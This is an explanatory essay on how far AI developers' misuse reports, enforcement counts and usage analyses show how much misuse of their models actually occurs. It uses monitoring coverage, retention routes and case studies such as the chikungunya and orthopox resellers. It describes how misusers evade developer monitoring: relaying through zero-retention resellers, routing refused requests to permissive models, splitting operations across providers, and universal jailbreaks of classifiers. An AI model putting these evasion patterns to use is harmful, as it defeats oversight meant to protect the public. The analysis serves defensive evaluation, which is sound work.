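# Does low observed misuse show that an AI model is not being misused?

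## What AI developers publish about misuse of their models

Companies that develop the large AI models behind assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude publish information about people who use those models to do harm. Misuse here means that a person or group uses an AI model to cause or prepare harm, or in deliberate breach of the developer's rules. It includes romance scams, covert propaganda, computer break-ins and laboratory work that could contribute to a biological weapon. Requests to a commercial model usually go to computers that the developer runs or supervises, where software and staff can examine them. The developer can also close the account that sent a request.

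Observed misuse is misuse that a developer has detected and recognised as such, whether or not the developer publishes it. It is at most a part of all misuse, and developers publish only part of it. How much they publish depends on the kind of publication and on how cases get into it.

### Three kinds of publication

In a threat report, a developer describes selected misuse operations that it has investigated and disrupted. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), about accounts that promoted a sham research institute, has separate sections on who the actors were, what they did with ChatGPT, what they did without it and how far their posts spread. Reports on hacking may also include technical traces, such as the network addresses an attacker used, which security teams elsewhere can check against their own logs. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse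 of AI* (2026) includes several lists of such traces.

Threat reports exist mainly to warn other defenders. Anthropic hopes that its findings will help other developers recognise similar patterns on their own platforms and give governments and civil society a clearer view of new threats. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) gives much the same reason. An earlier report of the same name (Nimmo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also states a political purpose. It places the work within OpenAI's case for "democratic AI" and presents the company's investigative tools as a protection against authoritarian regimes. None of these aims requires a representative sample. A case is worth publishing as a warning when other defenders might face the same technique and don't yet know about it, while another ordinary phishing message would teach them little.

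An enforcement count is a published number of bans, reports to authorities or police referrals. OpenAI gave one in November 2026, when it said that every week it acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts that take part in campaigns to copy its models, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). Such a count shows roughly how much a company enforces its rules. It can rise because the company hired more reviewers or widened a rule, even if users' behavior hasn't changed.

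A usage analysis automatically summarizes large numbers of conversations into aggregate patterns, designed to keep individuals unidentifiable, to describe what people do with a model in general, whether harmful or not. Of the three, it comes closest to a statement about frequency. For example, Engadget's *OpenAI has disrupted (more) Chinese accounts using ChatGPT to create social media* reports OpenAI's estimate that people use ChatGPT to detect scams three times as often as to create them. The value of that estimate depends on how well anyone can tell the two uses apart, since a scammer who wants a message polished and a recipient who wants to know whether it is genuine may paste in the same text.

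### Threat reporting since 2024

AI developers have been publishing reports on misuse of their models for less than three years. In mid-February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI disclosed that state-affiliated groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia had been using OpenAI's services to produce content and code and to research cybersecurity, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds actors from Russia, China, Iran, and Israel attempting to use*. That May, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) described five influence operations, which are covert, coordinated attempts to sway opinion under false identities. OpenAI rated none of them above the second of six levels on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far such an operation spreads. OpenAI's *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024) reported more than 20 operations and networks between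 January and October 2024, and its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported more than 40 networks since reporting began. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) still described a campaign with no meaningful reach beyond its own accounts, a Chinese-origin effort against American data centres. On October 8 of that year, OpenAI published a Russian operation that it placed on the fifth level, the first it had rated so high, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

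Google followed in January 2025 with a study of its Gemini assistant. The study found that state-backed hacking groups from more than 20 countries had used Gemini, but it found no novel techniques, TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini* reported. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers had deployed malicious software that uses AI to change its behaviour while it runs. New editions of the tracker came out in February, May, September and November 2026. The latest describes attackers who let AI agents scan for weaknesses, write the attack and test it, often with no person directing each step, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. Google's reports draw on different sources from the others. The May edition used evidence from Gemini, Google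 Threat Intelligence Group's own research and the work of Mandiant, Google's security firm, for clients who had been attacked, so a case in the tracker does not necessarily involve misuse of Gemini.

Anthropic published threat reports in March, August and November 2025, and most recently in September 2026. The latest report covers operations that the company broke up from December 2025 to August 2026, and sorts them into seven harm areas: hacking, influence operations, fraud, surveillance, misuse of biology, work on conventional weapons, and unauthorized distillation (training one model on another model's answers).

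Over these years, the reported cases have become more numerous and more serious. Misuse may have grown, or the companies may have gained users, hired investigators and learned where to look. The reports alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

### From a conversation to a published case

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a short web page, describes the work of the company's investigators in six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. A case can drop out at several points between the original conversation and publication, and the page gives no figures for how many do.

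An investigation begins with a signal, which Anthropic says can come from its detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners or publicly available information. One important tool is the classifier, an automated system that labels requests and answers as allowed, suspicious or forbidden. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily. Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell* reported that Anthropic traced the request to a reseller, an intermediary that sells access to a model, which served dozens of life scientists in a country where the company offers no service. That one flag exposed the reseller's whole customer base, but there was little past activity to examine because the reseller had used a channel with zero data retention, under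 which the provider does not keep the content of requests and answers. Anthropic also points out that when thieves use a customer's stolen access key, their activity appears to be the customer's own.

Misuse that raises no signal leaves no record in the developer's files, so the developer cannot count it. The developer could in principle count later losses, such as the flags it dismissed or the investigations it dropped.

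After software flags a request, a person has to decide whether it is misuse. Much of the difficulty comes from dual-use work, which can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Anthropic could not always determine whether the biological research it found was legitimate, and its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, called it "an incredibly nuanced situation" in The Tribune's *Spying, bioweapons, surveillance*. If a reviewer clears a harmful request, the misuse goes unobserved even though the software flagged it.

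Investigation takes skilled people's time, and a developer with more flags than its investigators can handle must leave some unexamined. Investigation can also show that an operation is larger than it first appeared. OpenAI's inquiry into the sham institute began with some AI-generated social media posts and ended with a website full of copied scholarship, an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia, and a set of Telegram channels. Had the investigators stopped early, they would have recorded the same operation as a few spam accounts. Detection also depends on luck and on how careless the operators are. The Russian operators in OpenAI's October 2026 report mostly used ChatGPT to write memos to their superiors about their own work. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, said in KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for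 influence campaigns* (2026) that this shortcut helped to get them caught.

Anthropic attributes a case to an actor only "where the evidence allows", and the evidence is often limited. OpenAI could not establish how a handful of people in Israel who seemed to represent the institute were connected with the operators in Russia, and in October, as CNA noted, it did not name the ultimate operators of either campaign. It still published both reports, so developers may disclose a case even when attribution is weak. But weak attribution makes cases harder to count, because investigators who don't know who is behind two clusters of accounts may not know whether they have found one operation or two.

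A ban applies to accounts, so the person behind them can return. According to Hindustan Times, after Anthropic banned the reseller's accounts in the chikungunya case and worked with partners to take down its relay, the operator was back within days under new identities, and within weeks Claude was again helping with write-ups of the research. Threat reports usually call such operations "disrupted", which is accurate about the accounts but not necessarily about the actor. If the actor returns and is not detected the second time, the further misuse goes unrecorded.

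Developers choose which cases of misuse to publish. Anthropic shares its findings "when relevant" with governments, industry partners and the public, so a case may be fully investigated but disclosed only in a private briefing. Anthropic warns that the cases it does publish "aren't typical misuse" and describes them as the most notable and novel activity it has identified. Published accounts may also be incomplete. In the biological cases, the company withheld the names of the researchers, their institutions, their countries and the pathogens, partly because some of the scientists may have meant no harm. A type of misuse may therefore be missing from a threat report because nobody attempted it, no tool flagged it, a reviewer let it through, nobody had time to pursue it, or it was too ordinary to publish.

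In the remaining step, "strengthen", which leads back to the first, Anthropic uses what it learned to improve its classifiers, policies and safeguards and so help prevent "similar misuse". Detection therefore improves fastest against the kinds of misuse that a developer has already caught, and a method that has never been flagged does not inform the next version of the classifier.

### Coverage, recall and detection probability

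Two quantities describe most of these losses, and theft from a library can illustrate them. Suppose thieves take 100 books in a year. Eighty leave by the main door, which has an alarm gate, and 20 by a side door, which has none. The gate sounds for 50 of the 80. The librarian, who is used to false alarms, lets ten of those 50 through and catches the other 40.

Coverage is the share of thefts that pass the gate at all, here 80 out of 100, or 0.8. Recall is the share of those that the library both detects and recognises as theft, 40 out of 80, or 0.5. Multiplying them gives the detection probability, the chance that the library catches any given theft:

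detection probability = coverage × recall = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

Coverage is the share of relevant misuse that passes through systems the AI developer monitors, and recall is the share of that covered misuse that its monitoring detects and recognises. The gate stands for the classifier and the librarian for the human reviewer, and a failure by either lowers recall. The side door stands for every route the developer doesn't monitor. Some of these routes run through other companies. OpenAI observed in February 2026 that threat actors may use different AI models at different points in their work. The reseller in the chikungunya case went further and built a system that automatically sent requests to a competitor's more permissive model when Claude refused them. Anthropic's logs show such a request ending in a refusal, although the work continues elsewhere.

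With a detection probability of 0.4, a librarian who catches four thieves in a month can estimate that about ten thefts took place. If more thieves learn about the side door and coverage falls to 0.08, the detection probability drops to 0.04, and four catches would then correspond to about a hundred thefts. The librarian sees four catches in both cases, but can tell them apart by counting the books at the end of the year. An AI developer has no equivalent count. It has to estimate its coverage and recall by other means, while people who misuse its models have every reason to look for ways to avoid detection.

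The difficulty is greatest when a developer reports finding almost no misuse. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that, apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse in its report involved Claude Fable or the Mythos class, its most capable models. Taken literally, this statement covers only the cases that Anthropic detected, recognised as misuse and selected for the report. Many readers will take it as a statement about what people have been doing with those models. Whether that reading is justified depends on when observing little misuse is good evidence that little occurred.

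## Stating the claim that misuse is absent

To judge whether a lack of detected cases supports an assurance about misuse, readers need to know what the assurance rules out. Some assurances rule out nothing definite. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) assesses the company's models as "generally posing a low risk of enabling malicious use" and gives existing controls on weapons proliferation as the reason. It also reports that Grok 4 performs well above human experts in biology, and that xAI had not evaluated the model's radiological or nuclear capabilities. A reader cannot tell what would count against that assessment: a thousand scams written with Grok, one attempted poisoning, or only a successful attack.

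*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) makes the same complaint about companies' tests for dangerous capabilities. For example, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but did not explain what test result would have shown that they could already do so.

### What the claim has to name

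Data can refute a claim that misuse is absent only if the claim specifies the model, the harm, the kind of actor, the route of access, the period and the severity. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly advises companies describing threats in advance to specify who attacks, which weaknesses and techniques they use, at what stage, and with what estimated impact.

xAI has made no such claim about Grok, but one might read: "Between August 2025 and August 2026, nobody without training in biology used Grok 4, through xAI's own apps or programming interface, to get substantial help towards releasing a pathogen that could kill more than a hundred people." One documented case would refute it. It is also far narrower than "low risk of enabling malicious use". It leaves out trained biologists, resellers' customers and every kind of fraud, and anyone who wants assurance about those has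 to ask for separate claims.

Each item missing from the claim gives its defender a way to dismiss counterexamples later. If the claim does not specify the route of access, the defender can exclude a case that involved a stolen key. If it does not specify the severity, the defender can dismiss a fraud that cost a pensioner their savings as too minor to count. A finding may also be precise on some points and not on others. *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (Anthropic, 2026) named the models and the period but set no severity threshold.

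### Four claims that people often run together

Even with these details settled, "misuse is not a problem" can mean four different things, and different evidence bears on each.

| Claim | What would refute it | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| No misuse was observed | One recognised case in the developer's own records | Threat reports and enforcement counts |
| Misuse is rare | A rate above a stated limit, after correction for what monitoring misses | Usage analyses; enforcement counts, if the developer also gives the number of accounts and an estimate of its detection probability |
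| Misuse gave little uplift | Actors who did clearly more harm with the model than they could have done without it | Threat reports, in part; experiments that compare people with and without the model |
| Misuse caused no harm | One victim whose loss investigators trace to the misuse | Threat reports that measure effects; evidence from police, banks, victims and security firms |

A developer that reports observing no misuse is describing only its own records. It can honestly say this even when misuse is common, and a journalist who finds a case it missed has not refuted the statement. The claim that misuse is rare covers all use of the model, so it needs a denominator, such as all conversations, all accounts, or everyone who tried to misuse the model.

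Uplift is how much more harm an actor can do with the model than without it. Misuse can be frequent even when uplift is small, for instance when scammers use a model to translate messages that an older translation program would have handled just as well. Small gains can still add up. If 100,000 fraudsters each take an extra $100 a month because a model saves them time, their victims lose $10 million more a month. But a model might give one person a lot of help towards a weapon, only for the police to arrest that person before anyone is hurt. It would then be wrong to claim that the model gave little uplift, even though it led to no harm.

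### OpenAI's "old playbooks" statement

In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that the threat actors it saw were adding AI to "old playbooks" to work faster, and that its models were not giving them any "novel offensive capability". How reassuring this is depends on which of the four claims a reader takes it to support.

OpenAI was not claiming that it had observed no misuse. In the report behind the claim, it described three hacking operations, scam networks that probably worked from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, and users with apparent links to Chinese government entities who wanted help with proposals for surveillance systems. It also described covert influence operations, including the return of "Stop News", a Russian operation that OpenAI had disrupted a year earlier.

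The statement doesn't address how rare misuse is, but two other figures in the report allow a rough calculation for scams. OpenAI had seen evidence that people use ChatGPT to identify and avoid scams millions of times a month. If "millions" means at least two million, and the ratio of scam-spotting to scamming is no higher than OpenAI's estimate of three to one, people used ChatGPT for scams more than 600,000 times a month. Scam use could therefore be common in absolute numbers but a tiny share of all conversations.

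The statement bears most directly on uplift, but it mixes two standards. OpenAI found no evidence that its model gave one Russian-speaking group developing malware any capabilities the group could not have obtained from public sources. The first standard is what anyone could find in principle, whereas uplift depends on what this group would have managed by itself, how quickly, and with how many mistakes. By the second standard, OpenAI's own evidence suggests some uplift. A Chinese-language group wrote phishing emails in Chinese, English and Japanese, and OpenAI thought the model probably helped it make fewer language errors and fix failing code faster. One scam operation generated a group chat among half a dozen imaginary investors, then translated it from Chinese in a single block. None of this is a novel offensive capability, but all of it could help the people involved deceive more victims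 in the same time.

OpenAI's finding of "no evidence" of novel capability is also limited to what OpenAI could see. Its models refused openly malicious requests, so the hackers mostly asked for harmless-looking pieces of code and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI would have largely missed a new capability that appeared only after assembly. It could not verify what happened outside its platform, including whether the Chinese-language group went on to automate its phishing with another company's model, an idea the group had researched through ChatGPT.

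OpenAI did not claim that the misuse caused no harm. It could at least measure the audience for Stop News, because the operation posted in public. The main account on X had 172 followers and no post with more than four retweets, while the most popular TikTok video had 63,300 views. OpenAI first placed the operation on the third level of the Breakout Scale, largely because British websites seemed to have become its partners. It revised that rating after VIGINUM, a French government agency that investigates foreign interference online, and other researchers found that the operators had probably planted their articles on those sites without the administrators' knowledge. Hacking and fraud have no comparable public audience figures, and their losses appear in the records of victims and their banks.

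Press coverage blurred these distinctions. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the lack of new tactics reflected "significant progress in countering criminal cyber operations". OpenAI had encouraged that reading by putting the finding under the heading "Progress against cyber operations". But criminals may also keep using old tactics because they work, and the finding does not distinguish between the two explanations.

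OpenAI also made its statement about ChatGPT in 2025, and two findings from Anthropic are a good reason not to repeat it about the models of late 2026. In September 2026, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, Anthropic said that even lone individuals can now create threats that would have been impossible a year earlier. Anthropic had also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that technical skill no longer separates high-risk actors from low-risk ones, but that orchestration, roughly the ability to coordinate the many parts of an attack, now does. One possible reason is uplift, meaning that the model supplies skill its users lack. Both findings concern Claude, and largely a later period, so they do not refute what OpenAI wrote.

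### What observed use adds to laboratory tests

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) proposes a way to judge how likely people are to use a given AI system for a given malicious purpose. It divides the inquiry into plausibility, performance and observed use.

Misuse is plausible if the system can do the harmful task at all, even once. Testers usually find out by red-teaming, which means playing the part of an attacker. A single success shows that the system can do the task. Failed attempts leave the question open, because a better prompt or an extra tool might have brought out an ability that the testers missed.

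Performance is how well, how reliably and at what cost the system does the task, compared with the alternatives. Goldstein and Sastry show why the comparison matters with a 2023 exercise in which students at MIT got chatbots to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. The exercise did not test whether a search engine would have served the students equally well, so it could not show uplift. Later studies that did make a comparison had less clear results.

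To assess observed use, investigators check whether people actually use the system for the harmful purpose. They look at who uses it, what exactly they do with it and how often. Their evidence comes from developers' monitoring, journalists, open-source investigators and incident databases.

The best argument for relying on observed use is that it shows what real actors do. Everything learned before release depends on guesses about who will misuse a system and how, and such guesses have a poor record. Goldstein and Sastry recount that in the 1980s, American government analysts feared that publishing the source code of encryption software would help the Soviets break into US networks. The problem that emerged was that criminals used encryption to hide. Experiments cannot show how all real actors would behave, since no researcher could ethically give a new model to a Russian propaganda agency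 to see how the agency uses it. Observation also sometimes reveals uses that a tester would be unlikely to think of. The scam centre in Myanmar that OpenAI banned had used ChatGPT to write to its victims, but also to draw up schedules and assign desks and dormitory places to its workers.

One well-documented case in a threat report proves that a kind of misuse happens, however likely it was to be detected. The absence of such a case is much weaker evidence that the misuse doesn't happen, because people who misuse a model try to avoid detection. Goldstein and Sastry warn that many malicious uses will probably go undetected, and that conclusions drawn from detected cases will be biased if the undetected ones differ systematically.

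Suppose that 90 careless criminals and ten skilled ones misuse a model, and that the developer catches half of the careless and a tenth of the skilled. It will catch 45 careless criminals and one skilled one, so the skilled make up 10 percent of the criminals but only about 2 percent of the observed cases. If only the skilled criminals gained something new from the model, the developer would see almost no sign of novel capability, and would truthfully report that. If it caught twice as many of each group, it would have 90 careless criminals and two skilled ones, and the skilled would still be about 2 percent of the observed cases.

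Goldstein and Sastry also point out that claims about covert activity are hard to falsify. This applies to alarming claims as much as to reassuring ones. If someone insists that there is a large amount of hidden misuse, and treats every quiet month as proof of how well it is hidden, no data could refute their claim. Like the developer, they should specify which model and which harm they mean, how much of it there is, and where traces should appear if they are right.

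### Deployment evidence in arguments that risk is low

Developers also use what they have or have not seen since release to make formal arguments about safety. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic assessed its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It mainly considered people without expert knowledge who would need dozens of answers over weeks or months.

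Anthropic's argument depended mostly on model capability and safeguards rather than on observed misuse. For its less capable models, Anthropic argued that they could give an attacker little help even with full access. For the more capable ones, it relied on safeguards, especially classifiers that block dangerous answers as the model produces them. It used evidence from deployment to show that these safeguards were holding. Since May 2025, Anthropic had learned of no publicly known "universal jailbreak", a trick that gets past the safeguards across a whole subject. It had also found none in private forums through its threat intelligence work, but added that it might simply have failed to get into the right forums. It concluded only that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks were rare, not that nobody had tried to make a weapon.

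The lack of reports carries some weight because Anthropic offered up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak, and more than 100 hackers a month took part. They did find jailbreaks, and Anthropic took longer to fix them than it had hoped. Anthropic had also made its argument testable by forecasting that effective public jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. A jailbreak that stayed public and unfixed for six months would have proved that forecast wrong. However, Anthropic had given less priority to offline monitoring, in which slower and more accurate classifiers examine conversations afterwards, because it had not found the results useful enough to act on. Offline monitoring could have shown how often real users got past the safeguards.

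Six months later, Anthropic changed the February rating from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic did so because it had discovered that its biological classifiers had not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had used these platforms for some 133 million exchanges, and the setting that turned off blocking had also prevented any review of the exchanges.

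Anthropic then had a model search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, all but 62 of which came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use. Anthropic judged that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the risk of an attack, partly because of this result and partly because most of the conversations were short. The overall rating still got worse, because finding one such gap made it more likely that there were others.

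It is impossible to say how many cases of misuse would have moved the rating by the same amount. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions, though he was discussing the rating for a different risk. The cause of the change is clearer, since Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms as a place where misuse could happen when it published its February rating.

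## Finding out which uses were monitored

A coverage table guards against omissions such as the contractor platforms. For the model and period named in the claim, it lists every route a person could have used to reach the model, including routes that break the developer's rules. For each route, it records what the developer could see, what the developer kept and for how long.

Weak monitoring of a route uses software that checks each request as it arrives and then discards it. Strong monitoring also lets software or staff look back over many requests together. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, used to explain the difference. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access and the security tools that can detect it in another.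 Each conversation looks like ordinary research, but together they may point to an attempted break-in.

How much this matters depends on the harm. A single message may reveal a request for a known poison, but Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* names state espionage and data extortion as campaigns that become visible only across many requests. The same table may therefore be right for some harms but not others.

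### The routes to Claude

The table below lists the main ways to access Claude and the places where people can do similar work without it. It is based on the policies in force in early December 2026, most of them from Anthropic's *API and data retention*.

| Route | What Anthropic can see | What it keeps, and for how long |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer accounts | Whole conversations, linked to an account | Content, for up to five years if the user allows training on it |
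| Business and programming access, standard settings | Requests and answers, linked to a customer that may have many users of its own | Content, normally for up to 30 days |
| Cloud partners | Depends on whether Anthropic or the partner handles the data | Anthropic's rules or the partner's; 30 days by default for the most capable models |
| Zero data retention | Each request as it arrives | Classifier results, and flagged content for up to two years |
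| Monitoring data held by the customer | Automated systems can search for patterns over time | Content can stay in the customer's own cloud account |
| Resellers | The reseller's account, often not the person behind it | Whatever the reseller's own route allows |
| Stolen credentials | Activity under the rightful owner's name | Whatever the owner's settings allow |
| Contractors and staff | Depends on internal settings, which can fail | Raw transcripts survived on the contractor platforms, but no record of flags |
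| Other companies' models | Nothing, unless the other company shares it | Nothing |
| Open-weight models on the user's own machines | Nothing | Nothing |

Consumer accounts have the best coverage in the table. The five-year figure comes from a policy that Anthropic had published by October 2025. Zero data retention has never applied to Anthropic's or OpenAI's consumer plans.

Even the standard setting for programmers takes some work to establish. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* says the company deletes requests and answers within 30 days. Its newer developer documentation also calls 30 days "standard", but the same page says the company does not keep conversation content by default, except for its most capable models. A careful reader will treat 30 days as an upper limit and ask which setting applied to the traffic in question.

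OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API traffic for up to 30 days by default. These logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier results. Approved customers can have their content excluded, but they then become responsible for ensuring their users follow OpenAI's rules. Customers that want OpenAI to store their data in Australia, Canada, Japan or the United Kingdom must use one of the arrangements that keep nearly all content out of the logs. If OpenAI observes less misuse among these customers than among American ones, the storage rules may be part of the reason.

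Cloud partners need more than one entry. Amazon handles the data on Amazon Bedrock, but Anthropic handles it on the similarly named Claude Platform on AWS. Google Cloud also offers one version that Google manages and another that Anthropic manages. Published counts may cover only some of these services. Anthropic says it detects child sexual abuse material on its "first-party services", so its count of reports to the authorities may leave out Claude as sold by other companies.

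The table includes a row for contractors because of two failures. The first was that the biological classifiers did not run. The second, reported by The Next Web, was that a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work. One of those models was Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable, which was open to them for roughly two weeks without the blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of the route from an outside tip and closed it the same day.

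A finished table still doesn't give a number for coverage, because coverage is a share of misuse, not traffic. Suppose nine-tenths of a model's traffic runs on routes where the developer can review past requests. If people who misuse the model chose their routes like everyone else, coverage in the strong sense would be 0.9. If they sought out the other routes, so that half of all misuse ran there, it would be 0.5. The developer's traffic statistics could be the same in both cases.

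### What zero data retention hides

Banks, hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want a provider that doesn't store what they send. Anthropic approves zero data retention for each organisation individually, and it still keeps the results of its safety classifiers for these customers. But it doesn't keep content that no classifier flagged, so it can't check later whether the classifiers missed misuse.

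Anthropic was able to use a model to search the contractors' messages for misuse because the transcripts still existed. It could not do the same for zero-retention traffic. With 30 days of retention, a search reaches back only a month. Anthropic recently searched 30 days of use that it linked to institutions of hostile states and counted about 35 research projects, mostly ordinary civilian work. But a research programme can run for years, and work that looks ordinary in one month may look different alongside the next month's work.

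Anthropic changed its rules for its strongest models twice in 2026. From June 9 it required that data from its Fable and Mythos models be kept for 30 days on every platform because, according to its *Covered Models*, some forms of misuse can be detected only across many requests. In August the company wrote that the rule would be unpopular with customers and might hurt its business, especially if competitors did not adopt a similar one. Competitors did not. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that on August 19 OpenAI announced a technique that it believed would let it serve its most advanced models safely without keeping business customers' data.

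Anthropic then relaxed its rule in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. It announced its own system that can leave the data in the customer's cloud account, and it let eligible customers use Fable without retention until that system was ready. Claims covering June to August 2026 can therefore rely on the 30-day rule for these models, but claims about the following autumn have to allow for the exceptions.

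The two companies' new systems both search for patterns across related requests, but they differ in who learns of a match. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that OpenAI receives a signal naming the type of activity, without the content, and can use it to decide whether to act. Anthropic describes flags that go directly to the customer, whose own staff handle them. That suits a bank worried about a rogue employee or a leaked key, but the bank may then find misuse that Anthropic's staff never examine and that never appears in Anthropic's threat reports. The arrangement is much weaker if the customer is the one misusing the model, so its effectiveness depends heavily on how carefully the developer decides who is eligible.

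### Two biological cases

The chikungunya case began when Anthropic's classifier blocked a request. Anthropic found evidence that the classifier had also blocked the related requests, and another developer might have ended the investigation there. Anthropic continued because of the subject and because the grant application presented the researchers as civilians, although a military institute was to host the work.

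The investigation found two groups using Claude in different ways. Dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, sent requests through a platform that disguised their location and passed the traffic to a zero-retention service. The platform's developers used Claude for their own work outside that service, through grey-market resellers and accounts under invented identities. They openly described academic researchers as customers who were sensitive to being blocked. Much of what Anthropic could reconstruct therefore probably came from the developers, while most of the scientists' own work was not visible to Anthropic.

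In May 2026 Anthropic banned every account it had linked to the platform. The operator returned within days and was soon developing the platform from ordinary consumer subscriptions. The scientists kept using Claude through partners with zero data retention. In a count of enforcement actions, the bans would appear to be a success, perhaps a large one, although the scientists still had access. Accounts did not correspond to people or operations in this case, because one operator went through a series of accounts and dozens of researchers used Claude without needing their own.

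When the platform still tried Claude first, refusals left a record with Anthropic. Later the developers sent biology questions straight to more permissive models, and tested that requests Claude would refuse did not reach it. Anthropic would then see fewer refused questions about viruses, just as it would if the scientists had lost interest in them. A fall in refusals is weak evidence of a fall in misuse when users can learn which requests a model refuses.

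The other case concerns orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the viruses that cause smallpox and mpox. Anthropic found an account that had been used to write a grant application for a state-associated laboratory with plans to work on live viruses. The account had a randomly generated email address, and its logins traced to infrastructure shared with a banned "account farm", a supplier of bulk accounts. A reseller turned out to be using the account to relay messages between Claude and more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

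One of those customers had used Claude Opus 5 to produce the entire application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design, dosing and statistical plan. The classifiers did not block it because the project aimed to weaken a virus by deleting a gene that disables the host's defences. Knowing what such genes do is just as useful to someone who wants to preserve or strengthen their effect.

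Someone who mistook this account for a single user would see a person with a dozen unrelated interests who spent one hour focused on poxviruses. If the account sent 30,000 messages and 100 of them were for the application, those 100 were a third of one percent of the total. They would barely change a risk score averaged over the account. Treating the relay as one user also distorts the count of people, since one ban cuts off more than a dozen people, whatever each of them was doing.

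It is also easy to mistake one actor's accounts for separate users. A small freelance team in Russia that wrote software for a swarm of attack drones had nine accounts, and used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. It would be wrong to count nine misusers, or eight harmless users and one misuser, because the same team held all nine accounts. The Chinese company Moonshot AI passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and used a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If the requests were spread evenly, each account sent fewer than six a day, about what a casual user might send.

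Moonshot's customers thought they were using its own model, Kimi, but a request from one of them reached Anthropic. That customer, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, had loaded surveillance footage of a single targeted person and asked for an analysis of that person's behaviour. In another case, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap access to "Claude" but secretly passed its customers' requests to another model. Resellers can therefore expose misuse to a developer or hide it, and an offender's belief about which model they used is not reliable evidence for either row of the table.

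### When the work is split between providers

In April 2026 Anthropic investigated a studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 people, who had been promised that everyone on the app was human. Claude wrote the personas' messages. A small model from another developer suggested replies for the real people the studio paid to make video calls, and an image-editing model produced the portraits.

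Each provider saw only part of the operation, and that part looked harmless. The instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companion service, and neither the deception nor the charging scheme was visible in any single exchange. A company that saw only the portraits would have had even less evidence of misuse. Anthropic shared its findings with the other developers, who could not have worked out the whole operation from their own logs.

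Keeping logs for longer does not help a provider detect misuse that someone has split across several companies. Suppose that a fraud has five steps, and that an investigator who sees any three of them will recognise it. A provider that handles all five can detect the fraud by reviewing its records. If the fraudster gives two steps to one company, two to another and one to a third, no company has enough to recognise it, even if each keeps complete logs for years. Nobody has observed the misuse, although every step passed through a monitored service. The companies can detect it only by sharing what they have seen, and they usually have no reason to do so until they suspect something.

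Sometimes the rest of the misuse happens entirely outside the monitored services. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence agency, covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic saw the platform being built and banned the consultant. But the finished platform runs on local models in the agency's own facilities, so the ban did not affect it, and Anthropic cannot tell from its logs whom the agency watches with it.

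### Whether coverage will shrink

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, an essay on sources of evidence about hacking with AI, calls providers' logs the clearest and most detailed source but predicts that they will become less informative. It argues that attackers would probably move away from hosted models if open-weight models became roughly as cost-effective, if safeguards on hosted models became too restrictive for attacks, or if most attacks turned out not to need the best models.

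The condition about cost can be met even if open-weight models remain less capable, because an attacker can run a weaker model for longer, or build specialised software around it, and get a similar result for the money. The condition about safeguards means that as a developer gets better at blocking attacks, attackers have more reason to work where it cannot see them. Observed misuse can therefore fall while actual misuse rises. Suppose that 1,000 attacks take place in a year, 800 of them on hosted models, and that developers detect half of those 800, or 400. Two years later there are 1,500 attacks, but only 600 are on hosted models. If developers still detect half of the attacks on hosted models, they find 300, a quarter fewer than before, even though the total number of attacks has grown by half.

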